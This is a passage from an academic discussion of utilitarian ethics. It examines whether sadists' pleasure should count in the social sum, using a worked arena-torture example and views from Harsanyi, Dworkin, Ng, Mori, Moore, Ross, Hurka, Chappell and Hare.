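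Excluding envy and resentment raises a further problem, because they are often painful. Suppose a fifth of each bystander's distress is hatred of the cheering crowd. If Harsanyi's rule excludes that part, the total for the games rises from −1,300 to −1,240. The change is small, but a hedonist who makes it has to say that the attitude behind a pain can keep it from counting.

Harsanyi knew he had a list of excluded preferences but no general test for which to exclude. In a footnote he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need only respect people's legitimate interests. Antisocial preferences would then be one kind of illegitimate interest. But Nelson never gave a clear criterion of legitimacy, and Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion, adding that a satisfactory theory of legitimacy would be a major step forward for utilitarians. Without one, it is hard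 to answer the suspicion that the list just records which desires we already disapprove of.

Harsanyi's own equal-chance test makes the exclusion look even more like an addition to his theory. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 901 people has about a two-in-three chance of being a sadist, and so would want to know how much the sadists enjoy themselves. Harsanyi has to tell the chooser to ignore that enjoyment, but the idea of an equal chance doesn't explain why.

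Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, makes a similar point against moving from actual to true preferences. Regan asks what good it does me if events satisfy the preferences I would have after perfect reflection but frustrate the ones I have. The natural answer is that better-informed preferences lead to a more enjoyable life. Regan replies that they may not, since reflection can replace desires we can satisfy with desires we can't. The answer also assumes that enjoyment is what matters, which preference utilitarians deny.

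Regan was discussing misguided preferences, not malicious ones, but his argument applies to both. If getting what one wants is the fundamental good, a sadist who gets what he wants has received some of it, and ignoring that good requires a reason based on something else. Harsanyi would say that the reason is goodwill, and that utilitarianism is just goodwill made systematic. But a utilitarian's goodwill normally extends to people whose gains hurt others, including the football fans whose match keeps Jones in agony, and Harsanyi's rule still counts their enjoyment. So the rule excludes the sadist's preference because of his motive, and utilitarians usually ignore the motives behind desires.

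Harsanyi returned to the subject in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), his contribution to Seanor and Fotion's *Hare and Critics* (1988). That collection discusses R. M. Hare's moral philosophy and includes Hare's point-by-point replies. Unlike Harsanyi, Hare counted even a fanatic's hatred at full strength. He relied on everyday moral principles to restrain malice, but as Ten's chapter on The Victorian Web explains, he chose those principles by a fuller calculation, made with complete knowledge of the facts. If we read the figures in the worked example as strengths of desire and remove the bystanders, that fuller calculation gives the games +200, whereas Harsanyi's gives −1,000.

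### Dworkin's wider exclusion

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out much more. In *Taking Rights Seriously*, he defined a personal preference as one for your own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and an external preference as one about what other people should do or have. He allowed individuals to act on at least some external preferences in their own lives, but argued that governments should ignore all of them, kind or cruel. In an example that Ten reports, the harm that cruelty does to children counts in favour of a law against it, but the majority's preference that nobody be cruel to children does not. The political theorist Robert Goodin also defended screening preferences before adding them up, which he called "laundering" them.

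Dworkin was writing about preferences and political decisions. To compare his rule with the others, we apply it to feelings and assume for now that both the sadists' pleasure and the bystanders' distress are outward-looking. The table also includes the case of the two men who live together among 300 disgusted neighbours.

| What the sum leaves out | The games | The couple |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | −100 | −200 |
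| Antisocial feelings | −1,300 | −200 |
| All outward-looking feelings | −1,000 | +100 |

The middle row assumes that the neighbours are sincerely disgusted but bear the couple no ill will. If the neighbours hate the couple, Harsanyi's rule gives the couple +100 as well. Only the rule in the last row lets us condemn the games and permit the couple's life together without asking about the neighbours' motives, which is a considerable attraction.

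However, the last row does not save the common defence of utilitarianism. Only the victim's 1,000 units remain in the sum for the games, and they would be enough to condemn the torture even if nobody else had heard of it. A defender who adopts this rule no longer needs the bystanders' repulsion and isn't entitled to count it.

### The charge of double counting

Dworkin thought counting external preferences corrupts utilitarianism, because it counts some preferences twice. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some residents who never swim still want the pool, because they approve of swimming and think the theatre immoral. According to Dworkin, each swimmer then benefits from both his own preference and somebody else's.

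H. L. A. Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights*, an essay in Nino's collection *Rights* (1992), that this is not double counting. The swimmer has one preference and his neighbour has another, and each counts once. Joseph Raz and Ten make the same reply. Real double counting would give a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. Hart thought ignoring the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", and presumably just as bad. He recalled that when England legalised homosexual acts in 1967, the disinterested support of liberal heterosexuals may well have tipped the balance. Nobody could fairly complain that counting that support along with other heterosexuals' opposition failed to treat people as equals.

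The charge of double counting is even less useful against sadists. In Dworkin's example, one person's preference reinforces what another person wants for himself. A sympathetic bystander's preference does this, because she and the victim both want him spared, but a sadistic spectator's does not. If double counting were the problem, a utilitarian would have a reason to leave out the bystander's sympathy and keep the sadist's pleasure, which would move the total towards approving the games.

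Hart saw that Dworkin had to argue differently about hostile preferences. Dworkin held that when someone loses a liberty because of other people's hostility, the decision treats that person as less worthy of concern and respect. Hart answered that this is an objection to the content of the preference, not to its being external. He also doubted that losing such a vote is always an insult, since the result may only mean that the minority has too few supporters and should find more.

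That is a reasonable thing to tell people who have lost a vote about a swimming pool, but a poor thing to tell the man in the arena. Hart, however, also thought some liberties too precious to leave to any count, even one that leaves out external preferences. He found it "fantastic" to suppose that people who are denied the freedom to worship or to love complain chiefly of unequal respect rather than the loss of that freedom. Likewise, the victim would surely complain mainly about being thrown to the lions, and it would not help him if the organisers had used a fairer count to reach the same decision.

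Ten argues that even if Dworkin is right about equal concern and respect, excluding external preferences rests on a right to fairness, not on anything internal to utilitarianism. Anyone who says that external preferences corrupt the sum must already believe that it should contain only personal ones. Dworkin thought utilitarianism was popular because it appeared to treat everyone as an equal. Ten suggests that it also appeals to people because it counts happiness regardless of where they find it, and many find it in helping others or working for a cause.

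Ten changes the swimming pool example to show how the exclusion would disadvantage such people. Some parents dislike swimming and would enjoy a theatre, but they care much more about their children's enjoyment of a pool. Dworkin's rule counts their wish for the theatre but ignores their stronger wish for the pool. If they had merely liked to sit beside the water and watch, the rule would have counted that. Leaving out everything outward-looking would also reduce the couple's total from +100 to +60 if 20 of each man's 50 units came from delight in the other's happiness.

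### Sadists who only want a thrill

Dworkin's definitions cast some doubt on the assumption we have made so far, that a spectator's malicious pleasure reflects an external preference. The spectator wants a seat, a view and an exciting afternoon for himself. Described that way, his preference is personal, like that of the people who enjoy sitting by the pool.

Dworkin drew two further distinctions, which Hart sets out in a note. A white man may want to be among white people only because he is prejudiced against black people. Dworkin called such a preference parasitic on an external one and left it out of the sum. But if a white applicant wants a law school to exclude black candidates only because this improves his own chances, Dworkin counted the preference as personal, since the applicant treats their exclusion merely as a means.

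A Roman who hates Christians and goes to see one die resembles the prejudiced man, so his pleasure should be left out. But another Roman may have nothing against the victim and simply find screaming exciting. He treats the victim's agony as a means to a thrill, and would be just as happy with any other source of the same thrill. By Dworkin's test, his preference seems to be personal, and it counts. If all 600 spectators are like him, and the bystanders' feelings are external, the total is

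W = 1,200 − 1,000 = +200

which is worse for the victim than the original −100. The wider exclusion has removed the people who felt sorry for him and kept the people who enjoyed his death.

Dworkin could reply that the thrill is parasitic after all, because it depends on someone else's pain. But then the law school applicant's preference, which depends on someone else's exclusion, looks parasitic too. He could instead say that using a man's agony for entertainment is disrespectful whether or not one hates him. This seems right, but it confirms Hart's suspicion that the preference is excluded because of its content.

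Gains that nobody would call malicious also remain in the sum, so leaving out malice protects the victim from people who enjoy his pain but not from people who profit from it. Suppose 600 innkeepers detest the games but each gain 2 units from the visitors, and nobody else benefits. Their preference for more customers is personal, so it still counts, and with the bystanders left out the total is again +200.

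### Wanting and feeling

Both exclusions began as rules about preferences, whereas a hedonist counts pleasures and pains. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng explains why this matters in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng, 1999) by distinguishing minding about other people from being concerned for them. A woman minds if she feels bad when she learns that others are suffering, and she is concerned if she would choose to be less happy so that they could be happier.

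To show that pure concern exists, Ng imagines that the Devil makes you press one of two buttons within two seconds. One gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice as soon as you make it, so you will never feel guilty or proud. Ng thinks most people would press the second button even though it makes them less happy, because they care about others apart from any effect on their own feelings.

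Ng argues that a social sum should ignore such concern, because it already includes the welfare that the concern is about. Suppose one person cares only about himself, while another gives his welfare half as much weight as her own. There are two options:

| | His welfare | Her welfare | Sum of welfare | Sum of preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Option x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Option y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

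The strength of her preference is her own welfare plus half of his, which gives 8 for x and 5 for y. The strength of his is just his own welfare. Although she prefers x, the sum of their preferences favours y, because her generosity makes his welfare count one and a half times.

This is a better version of Dworkin's charge. Hart was right that adding preferences doesn't count anyone's preference twice, but if we care about welfare, it does count some people's welfare more than once.

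Malice reverses the effect. Suppose that each of the 600 sadists coldly wants the victim to suffer, gets no pleasure from it, and gives the victim's welfare a weight of minus one five-hundredth. The victim's loss of 1,000 then satisfies each sadist's preference by 2 units, just as in the original example. In the sum of preferences, the victim's welfare has a total weight of

1 − 600/500 = −0.2

so, apart from the bystanders, the sum improves as he suffers more. This is absurd, and Ng's rule prevents it. It counts the victim's welfare once and ignores what the cold sadists want. With the bystanders' felt distress included, the games score −1,300.

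But if the sadists enjoy the torture, each of them gains 2 units of happiness, and Ng's rule counts every unit, so the total returns to −100. A crowd that wants the man to die but feels nothing doesn't affect the sum, while a large enough crowd can justify his death by enjoying it. Most of us would think that neither the crowd's desire nor its enjoyment should count.

Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, takes a similar approach to a case like the arena. He considers a man who demands a universal freedom to rape. Ng counts the rapists' gain in welfare, but rejects the demand if the victims and the people frightened of becoming victims would lose more in total.

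Ng has a good reason for keeping feelings about other people in the sum. If one of two equally capable people must die, and only one has many relatives who love her, most of us hope that she survives, because her death would cause more grief. Ng objects that a rule like Dworkin's would ignore a mother's sorrow at the death of her child, which may hurt her more than starvation would. He makes the same complaint about Harsanyi, who by 1995 wanted to exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones. For a hedonist this objection is decisive, because the mother's sorrow is a pain and the sadist's enjoyment is a pleasure, even though both feelings are about someone else.

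### A theorem about each person's own sphere

A principle more basic than a list of bad motives might justify the exclusion. The economist John Mori proves a theorem of this kind in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026). He supposes that each person has his own set of possible outcomes, such as what he consumes or what happens to him, and that a social outcome combines one outcome for each person. People may care about one another's outcomes in any way, for good or ill, subject to an assumption described below. Both individuals and society rank gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

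The theorem has two main conditions:

1. Mutual independence: a person does not care how his own outcome is correlated with other people's, as long as his own chances and everyone else's joint chances stay the same.
2. Individual sovereignty: when two gambles differ only in one person's chances, society ranks them as that person does.

Given mutual independence, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part. Mori proves that society then respects sovereignty if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of the self-regarding parts alone, with a positive weight for each person.

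If two gambles differ only in how one person's outcome is correlated with other people's, he is indifferent between them, so by sovereignty society must be indifferent too. Since this is true of every person, society's utility must be a sum of separate terms, one for each person's outcome. Society must also rank gambles over each person's own outcome as he does, so his term must be his self-regarding utility multiplied by some positive number.

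Suppose that in the arena, whether the lions maul the victim changes only the victim's own outcome. Society must then follow his preference, even if a million people want him mauled and nobody else objects. With equal weights the total is −1,000, as it was when we left out every outward-looking feeling, and the result does not depend on anyone's motives.

The spectators, however, probably violate mutual independence. Suppose a sadist can choose between two coin tosses. With the first, he is either in the arena while the lions maul the man, or at home while the man goes free. With the second, he is either in the arena while nothing happens, or at home while the lions maul the man. His chance of being in the arena and the man's chance of being mauled are the same in both, but he much prefers the first because he wants to be there to see the mauling. The theorem therefore covers sadists who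 are pleased that a man is suffering somewhere, but not those who want to watch.

We could avoid this by describing a spectator's own outcome as the thrill he feels. Mori allows individual outcomes to include people's experiences of a policy, and a hedonist would insist on it. But then the thrill belongs to the spectator's own sphere and counts. Each bystander's horror counts too, and with equal weights the total is again −100. (The thrill and the mauling also tend to occur together, so not every combination of outcomes is possible. Mori extends the theorem to such cases, where the strength of sovereignty depends on which combinations are possible.) We can apply the theorem once we know where each person's sphere ends, but the hedonist and his critic disagree about where it ends.

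Sovereignty also conflicts with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer whatever everybody prefers. Suppose two enemies would each lose 1 unit from a pinprick but gain 2 from knowing that the other had been pricked. Each would prefer both being pricked to neither, since each would end up 1 unit ahead. Mori's sum leaves out the gains from knowing about the other's pinprick, so this outcome scores −2 and ranks below pricking neither. Mori therefore gives up the Pareto principle.

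Eden and Piacquadio (2026) keep the assumption that social welfare rises whenever any individual's utility rises, and reach nearly the opposite result. As Mori describes their model, each person's utility is the sum of a self-regarding part, about their own consumption, and an other-regarding part, about the consumption of everyone in society. The other-regarding parts turn out to determine the social ranking almost entirely. So economists who start with much the same picture of human preferences can end up either ignoring outward-looking preferences or basing the ranking mostly on them, depending on whether they respect each person's own sphere or the wishes that everyone shares.

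Even in Mori's theory, outward-looking preferences can still affect the sum, since they may influence the weights given to people's welfare. Mori defends setting these weights so that society's ratio between any two people's weights is the geometric mean of the ratios that all the individuals would choose. This requires everyone to give everyone else some positive weight, so it cannot include sadists who give the victim's welfare a negative weight, but it can include people who hold him in contempt and give his welfare very little. If the other 900 people each give the victim a hundredth of the weight they give anyone else, and he weighs everybody equally, his loss of 1,000 units counts for only about 10. Eleven people who each gained a unit of innocent fun could then outweigh it.

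### Whether the remaining theory is utilitarian

Sen and Williams argue in their introduction that anyone who gives personal preferences more weight than external ones has given up utilitarianism. A man may not want to read a certain book, but want even more strongly that a woman not read it. If we give his stronger desire less weight because what she reads is her business, we are considering more than how much welfare each of them would have. That contradicts the utilitarian claim that only people's welfare makes consequences better or worse.

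One could relax that claim by treating welfare only as a precondition of value. Nothing would matter unless somebody wanted or enjoyed it, but how much it mattered would also depend on other things. Sen and Williams point out the awkward result that something might be very valuable as long as it gave one person the faintest satisfaction, then become worthless when that satisfaction disappeared.

The economist James Mirrlees preferred to redefine "utility". He suggested ignoring some effects on other people, for instance when the man who objects to the woman's reading could decide not to be unhappy about it. Sen and Williams question how far one can redefine utility and still call the theory utilitarianism. The suggestion also fits the arena badly because, although a sadist might be able to find enjoyment elsewhere, a bystander who hears a man screaming cannot easily decide not to mind, and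 many of us would think less of her if she could.

A preference utilitarian can perhaps accept Sen and Williams's conclusion. Harsanyi had already corrected preferences that rested on ignorance or confusion, so leaving out malicious preferences was one more correction, even if he could not fully justify it. This is harder for a hedonist, who can ignore the sadist's pleasure only by giving up either the duty to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain or the claim that every pleasure is good.

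## Making the worth of a pleasure depend on what it is taken in

A utilitarian who gives up the claim that every pleasure is good can still add everything up by letting a pleasure's value depend on its object, meaning what the person is pleased about. Enjoying a friend's promotion may then be worth more than enjoying a stranger's agony, even if the two pleasures are equally intense and equally long.

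In the formula, this means multiplying the sadists' term by a weight, w:

W = wnS − V − mD

If the weight w is 1, the total is the original hedonic sum. A weight between 0 and 1 discounts the sadists' pleasure, and a weight of 0 ignores it, which gives the same total as Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences. If w is negative, the pleasure counts against the torture.

### Moore's universe of cruel minds

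The philosopher G. E. Moore in effect argued for a negative weight in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined a universe containing only minds absorbed in the worst kind of cruelty, with no hope that they would ever think of anything else, and judged it far worse than no universe at all. Smart judged a very similar case the opposite way, ranking the deluded sadist's universe above an empty one.

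Moore holds that cruelty is just as odious when the pain is imaginary, which is his reply to the objection that we are really condemning the pain these minds contemplate. He also thinks nobody can avoid judging that increasing the delight while the amount of pain stays the same makes things worse. In the worked example, raising each sadist's pleasure from 2 units to 3 adds 600 to the hedonic sum, but Moore would say that it makes the games worse.

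Moore explained this by his principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought pleasure had little value by itself, but could greatly improve a good state of mind and make an evil one worse. Pain could do the reverse. If a spectator felt wretched while he gloated, his state of mind would be better as a whole than if he only enjoyed himself, provided the pain was not too intense. Moore used the same principle to defend retributive punishment.

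### How low the weight has to be

With a positive weight, the threshold number is (V + mD)/(wS). The table uses the figures from the worked example, with 300 bystanders.

| Weight w | W with 600 sadists | Threshold number |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −100 | 650 |
| 0.5 | −700 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | −1,180 | 6,500 |
| 0 | −1,300 | none |
| −0.5 | −1,900 | none |

Halving the weight given to malicious pleasure doubles the number of sadists needed for the sum to favour the torture, but at any positive weight, enough sadists would still tip it. Even at a weight of 0.01, the number needed is 65,000, and a broadcast could easily reach that many people. Saying only that malicious pleasure is worth less than other pleasure therefore raises the number needed without answering the verdict objection. The counting objection also remains, because each sadist's pleasure still counts in favour of the torture.

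The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross did not think malicious pleasure added any value. *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists pleasure among four intrinsic goods, along with virtue, knowledge and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to William David Ross*, he thought pleasure was only prima facie good, because the pleasures of lust and cruelty are bad. In *The Nature of Goodness*, a lecture in his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he wrote that we have no duty to produce such pleasures for anyone, but do have a duty to improve people's characters so that they do not have them. On this view, a guard would have no reason to admit one more sadist to the arena.

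Ross also considered the view that a cruel pleasure is good as a pleasure but bad as something immoral, and that the badness always outweighs the goodness. One might object that a pleasure could be very intense but only slightly immoral. If the immorality counted for −3 however intense the pleasure, a pleasure of 2 units would contribute −1, but a pleasure of 5 would contribute +2, and a large enough crowd could again justify the torture. Ross thought this objection failed because a man can enjoy cruelty intensely only if he intensely wishes to hurt someone. The badness therefore grows with the pleasure, as it would if each unit of cruel pleasure had the same negative weight.

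This seems right about a torturer who has waited years for his revenge. It is less convincing about a spectator who bears the victim a little ill will but has a wonderful afternoon because of the wine and the noise of the crowd.

### Enjoying what deserves to be enjoyed

Robert Adams and Fred Feldman also make the value of enjoyment depend on its object, but they are mainly concerned with what makes a person's own life go well. Adams, whose *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) Law quotes, holds that a good life is "characterized by enjoyment of the excellent". Ordinary physical pleasure normally qualifies, because Adams thinks it is an enjoyment of healthy life, which he counts as an excellence. Gloating over someone's misfortune does not qualify, and Adams thinks it makes the gloater's life less excellent.

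In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Feldman sets out a theory he calls Desert-Adjusted Intrinsic Attitudinal Hedonism. "Attitudinal" means that the pleasure is an attitude, such as being pleased that one's friend has recovered. "Desert-adjusted" means that the pleasure's value depends on how far its object deserves to please anyone. If a man's agony does not deserve to please anyone at all, pleasure taken in it has zero weight. Feldman offers this as one form hedonism could take and does not argue that it is the correct one.

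Law points out that these theories mirror each other. Adams holds that the good is excellent activity, which has value only if it is enjoyed, whereas Feldman holds that the good is enjoyment, which has value only if its object is worthy. On either theory, the spectator's thrill has no value, because its object is not worthy. In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, Hurka (2019) explains that theories combining a subjective state such as pleasure with an objective good such as knowledge rely on Moore's principle. Adams's view has much the same structure.

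### Hurka's rules for pleasure in evil

The philosopher Thomas Hurka has worked out the most systematic account of malicious pleasure. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka’s Recursive Account*, gives a simplified version, which comes to three rules:

1. Pleasure is good, and pain is evil.
2. Pleasure in something good is good, and pain at something good is evil.
3. Pleasure in something evil is evil, and pain at something evil is good.

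The account is recursive because its rules apply to their own results. The sadist's pleasure in pain is evil, so someone else's delight in that pleasure is evil too.

The sadist's enjoyment falls under two of the rules. It is good because it is a pleasure, and evil because it is a pleasure in something evil. If the evil is one and a half times as great as the good, w is −0.5. The sum still includes a good on the torture's side, which may not satisfy someone who thinks malicious pleasure should not count in favour of torture at all.

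Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, describes two ways of reading Moore's principle about pleasure in evil. On one, the vice destroys the pleasure's value, so the pleasure has no goodness. On the other, the pleasure keeps its value and the combination contains an additional evil. The totals can come out the same, but the readings suggest different reactions. If the pleasure keeps its value, there is something about the sadist's enjoyment to be glad of, however much more there is to regret.

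Hurka argues that it would be circular to make every pleasure's goodness conditional on its not being a pleasure in evil. Suppose Anna enjoys a walk, Ben is envious and pained by her enjoyment, and Clara gloats over Ben's envy. To deny that Clara's pleasure is good, we must first know that Ben's envy is evil, and to know that, we must know that Anna's pleasure is good. But on the conditional view, we cannot call any pleasure good until we have identified all the evils, including Ben's envy.

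Hiller shows that we can escape the circle by restricting the first rule to pleasures and pains that are not about other pleasures or pains, and leaving the rest to the later rules. Anna's enjoyment of her walk is good, so Ben's envy is evil, and so is Clara's gloating. The sadist's pleasure is about somebody's pain, so it never counts as good. This version fully answers the counting objection.

### Switching off the sadists' pleasure

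One way to find the sign of w is to imagine switching off the sadists' pleasure during the torture, as Chappell does. If switching it off would be good, as he is inclined to think when the sadists are malicious, w is negative. If it would be bad, w is positive, and if it would make no difference, w is zero.

In *Conscientious Sadism*, Chappell imagines sadists who are sincere utilitarians. They know that their victim's suffering is bad, and would prefer to have the same pleasure without it. Each would agree to be tortured if this gave the others greater pleasure. Neither option is available, so they torture an unwilling innocent person. At first he thinks that switching off *their* pleasure would be bad, but he then distinguishes two kinds of conscientious sadist.

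Incidental sadists want pleasure, and a quirk in their psychology happens to make them feel it when they watch someone suffer. They don't want anyone to suffer for its own sake. Chappell thinks these people are good-willed, and perhaps not really sadists, since a pleasure caused by suffering need not be a pleasure *in* suffering. Duty-constrained sadists do want others to suffer, but hold back unless the torture would produce more pleasure than pain. When it would, they get an illicit thrill. Chappell suggests that satisfying such a bad desire plausibly has no value.

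If this is right, the weight w is positive for incidental sadists and zero for duty-constrained ones. The pleasure of 651 incidental sadists, counted at full weight, would bring the total back to +2. The victim's protection would again depend on the psychology of the people watching him, which he would have no way of knowing.

Chappell wonders whether we could separate the duty-constrained sadist's raw feeling of pleasure from the evil attitude behind it, and count only the feeling as good. He suspects we may not be able to, because the pleasure might be a different one without the attitude.

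Other people's intuitions conflict with Chappell's. Moore thought that enjoying something evil was considerably worse if one knew it was evil, so he would presumably judge the duty-constrained sadists more harshly than spectators who never think about it. Chappell allows that these sadists may be fairly decent people. One of his readers would switch off even their pleasure, and thinks we would have to if other things were equal. Another isn't sure that the pleasure people take in playing pranks on their friends, or in an evil-doer's frustration, is bad in the same way.

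This second reader also asks whether we should torture another innocent person if that were the only way to prevent the sadists' pleasure. He thinks doing so would be perverse, however many sadists there were. But if w is −0.5, each sadist's 2 units of pleasure contribute −1 to the sum. If nobody else finds out about the second torture, it lowers the sum by 1,000 units, so the sum is higher with the second torture once there are more than 1,000 sadists. A negative weight removes the threshold above which the sadists' pleasure justifies the first torture, but it creates another above which preventing that pleasure justifies a second.

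Giving sadistic pleasure a weight of zero avoids both thresholds, but then there is nothing good about ending even the malicious sadists' pleasure. One could keep the negative weight and add a rule that many small evils cannot outweigh one person's agony. But if the rule also applied to small goods, it would have protected the first victim without any change to the weight.

### When distress is the right response

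If delight is the wrong response to a man's agony, distress is presumably the right one. This makes it harder to count the bystanders' distress as just another harm. To allow for this, we can give it a weight of its own, u:

W = wnS − V − umD

The common defence assumes that u is 1. But Ross thought that pain at another person's misfortune could be morally good, and he excluded morally good pains from our duty to prevent pain. u is zero if such pain counts for nothing, and negative if its goodness outweighs its painfulness.

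Hurka thinks that compassionate pain is good as compassion and evil as pain. He points out that we sometimes keep bad news from our friends to spare them the pain of sympathising with us. Hiller adds that if sympathetic pain were simply good, we ought to go around telling people about our troubles. This is a good reason not to ignore the painfulness, but it doesn't determine how much of its original weight the pain keeps.

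The next table gives the totals for the original 600 sadists and 300 bystanders, assuming that all the bystanders' distress is compassion for the victim.

| Weight on the sadists' pleasure | Distress is a harm (u = 1) | Distress counts for nothing (u = 0) | Distress is a good (u = −1) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −100 | +200 | +500 |
| 0.5 | −700 | −400 | −100 |
| 0 | −1,300 | −1,000 | −700 |
| −0.5 | −1,900 | −1,600 | −1,300 |

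A defender who counts the sadists' pleasure in full can condemn the torture only if the bystanders' distress counts as a harm. If he decides that their distress is a fitting response with no negative value, the total rises from −100 to +200. If he gives the sadists' pleasure a weight of zero or less, he can condemn the torture without counting the bystanders' distress.

But treating compassion as a good can produce a new threshold, a number of bystanders above which the torture is better than doing nothing. Suppose that the sadists' pleasure counts for nothing, and that each bystander's compassion adds 5 units as a good and subtracts 1 unit as pain. The 300 bystanders then add 1,200 units, which raises the total to +200, so their compassion makes the torture better than doing nothing.

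Hurka would reject this. He holds that a virtuous attitude always has less value than its object, so pain together with compassion for it can never be better than neither. But each bystander's compassion in the example is within this limit, since it is worth only 5 units and the victim loses 1,000. The limit rules out the result only if it applies to everyone's compassion taken together. Moore denied that it could ever be good for people to suffer so that others might pity them. That is surely right, but it does not follow just from adding up the value of each person's response.

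Hurka's rules also have an awkward consequence for the two men whose life together disgusts their neighbours. If the neighbours are pained by the couple's happiness, their disgust is evil both as a pain and as hatred of something good. If this raises u to 1.5, the total for the couple falls from −200 to −350. The neighbours' attitude is their own fault, but its badness still lowers the total for the couple's living together, and more vicious disgust lowers it further.

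Hiller suggests a simpler account that avoids this. All pain is evil whatever its object, including sympathetic pain, and pleasure in evil remains evil. Hiller thinks we may believe sympathetic pain is good only because it tends to accompany good things, such as wishing someone well or helping him. This suits a defender who wants to condemn the torture, since he can count the sadists' pleasure against it and still count the bystanders' distress in full. But the total for the couple is still −200.

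### Good for the sadist, bad for the world

Feldman can say that pleasure is the only good, but he cannot say that every pleasure is good. In an encyclopedia entry on hedonism, Chris Heathwood notes that philosophers dispute whether theories like his count as hedonism. The doubt seems reasonable, since Feldman needs a standard for which objects deserve to please us, and he cannot derive it from the amount of pleasure they give.

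Heathwood also discusses the serial killer Ted Bundy, who enjoyed his victims' pain. Many people think his enjoyment made things worse. Heathwood replies on the hedonist's behalf that it is easier to believe the enjoyment was good *for Bundy* than that it made the world better. His benefit may even help explain why the case offends our sense of justice.

This distinction lets us keep S at 2 units as the measure of what the sadist gains, and use w for what his gain contributes to the value of the outcome. Chappell allows that sadism may benefit the sadist without the benefit having any moral weight. Law's argument that evil pleasure is good for the person who feels it is therefore no objection to Chappell's view, though it is one to Adams's and Feldman's.

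However, utilitarians usually hold that an outcome is better when the people in it have more well-being in total. Someone who follows Adams or Feldman can keep this principle but has to deny that the sadist gains. Admitting the gain, as Chappell's view allows, means giving up the principle.

Chappell mentions another possibility, that it is positively bad when good things happen to bad people. Ross compared two worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain, and judged it much better for the virtuous to have the pleasure than the vicious. This view concerns whether a person deserves pleasure, whereas Feldman's concerns whether the object of the pleasure deserves to be enjoyed. If a sadist goes to a chariot race instead, Feldman has no reason to discount his enjoyment, but someone who thinks a vicious man does not deserve to be happy might still discount it.

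### Where the weight comes from

One can still suspect these philosophers of choosing the weight to get the verdict they want. Feldman, whom Law quotes, openly adjusts hedonism to fit our "firm and unshakeable" judgements about which lives are good. That is a respectable way to build a theory, but a theory built this way cannot offer much independent support for those judgements.

Ross's account raises a different problem. He suggests that another person's pleasure is good in the sense that it is right for us to feel satisfaction in it. Ross was not a utilitarian, so he could explain goodness in terms of rightness. A utilitarian who explains the rightness of acts by the goodness of their results cannot borrow this account so easily, because he would need to know which responses are right before working out which results are good.

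Hurka has a better answer to Law, who asked for a reason to discount the sadist's pleasure that does not simply appeal to its immorality. Hurka's rule discounts the pleasure because the victim's pain is evil, which every hedonist already accepts, rather than because torture is wrong. *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (Hurka 2001) explains that malice is then an inappropriate attitude to something whose value we have settled separately, and that the account can fit within a consequentialist framework.

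But the threshold disappears only if the sadist's pleasure is at least as evil as it is good, and the rule that pleasure in evil is evil does not establish this. Hurka's three rules are compatible with a weight of 0.5 and also with a weight of −0.5. With 1,301 sadists and 300 bystanders, the total is +1 at the first weight and −2,601 at the second.

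## Judging rules and rights instead of single acts

A utilitarian can count malicious pleasure at full weight without letting it determine what happens in the arena, by using the sum to choose the rules people should live by rather than to judge each proposed torture. A simple rule against torture for fun would protect the victim whether 600 or 651 sadists attended.

### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

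In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, Hare imagines a fully informed utilitarian archangel who has to bring up ordinary children. The archangel would implant general principles so firmly that the children could not break them without "the greatest repugnance" and would feel indignant when others did. He would not teach them to work out the best total for each moral question, because they would lack the time and the facts and would deceive themselves in their own favour. A principle against torturing people for fun would surely be among those he implanted.

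Hare calls the everyday use of such principles intuitive thinking. Critical thinking uses complete knowledge of the facts to find the right answer in a particular case, and also selects the principles to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes the good that comes from people acting on a principle from the good that comes from their accepting it. A principle that allowed adultery when a marriage was already failing might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it correctly. But it might do less good in practice, because would-be adulterers easily persuade themselves that a marriage is failing. Organisers who want to sell tickets would presumably persuade themselves just as easily that there were enough sadists to justify the torture.

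An official who thinks he has found a case of justified torture should probably distrust his own calculation. Baron (2023) argues in *Richard M. Hare* that someone who firmly believes torture is never justified may do better to follow that belief than to think the case through, because self-serving biases so easily distort the thinking.

Hare knew the complaint that utilitarians give a sadist's desire weight in proportion to its strength, whereas most people give it no weight or count it against the act. He replied that common opinion developed to deal with cases we are likely to meet. In those cases the victim usually suffers more than the sadist enjoys himself, the sadist can often find other pleasures or even a cure, and the side effects of indulging him are enormous. On this view, our horror at the pleasure of 651 sadists outweighing one victim's suffering is a good response applied outside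 its proper range. McMahan observes that philosophers who reject appeals to moral intuition tend to think it illegitimate to use imaginary cases in this way.

However, Hare said that critical thinking could use imaginary cases, "even fantastic ones". If we read the figures in the worked example as strengths of desire, he has to agree that holding the games for 651 sadists is better than doing nothing. He denies only that our dismay is evidence against this. Ng, an equally committed utilitarian, holds that ultimate moral principles apply in all conceivable circumstances, so nobody can dismiss a counterexample for being hypothetical. That seems right if the sum is supposed to explain what makes torture wrong. Failure in strange cases would not count against a theory meant only to identify wrong acts reliably in ordinary life.

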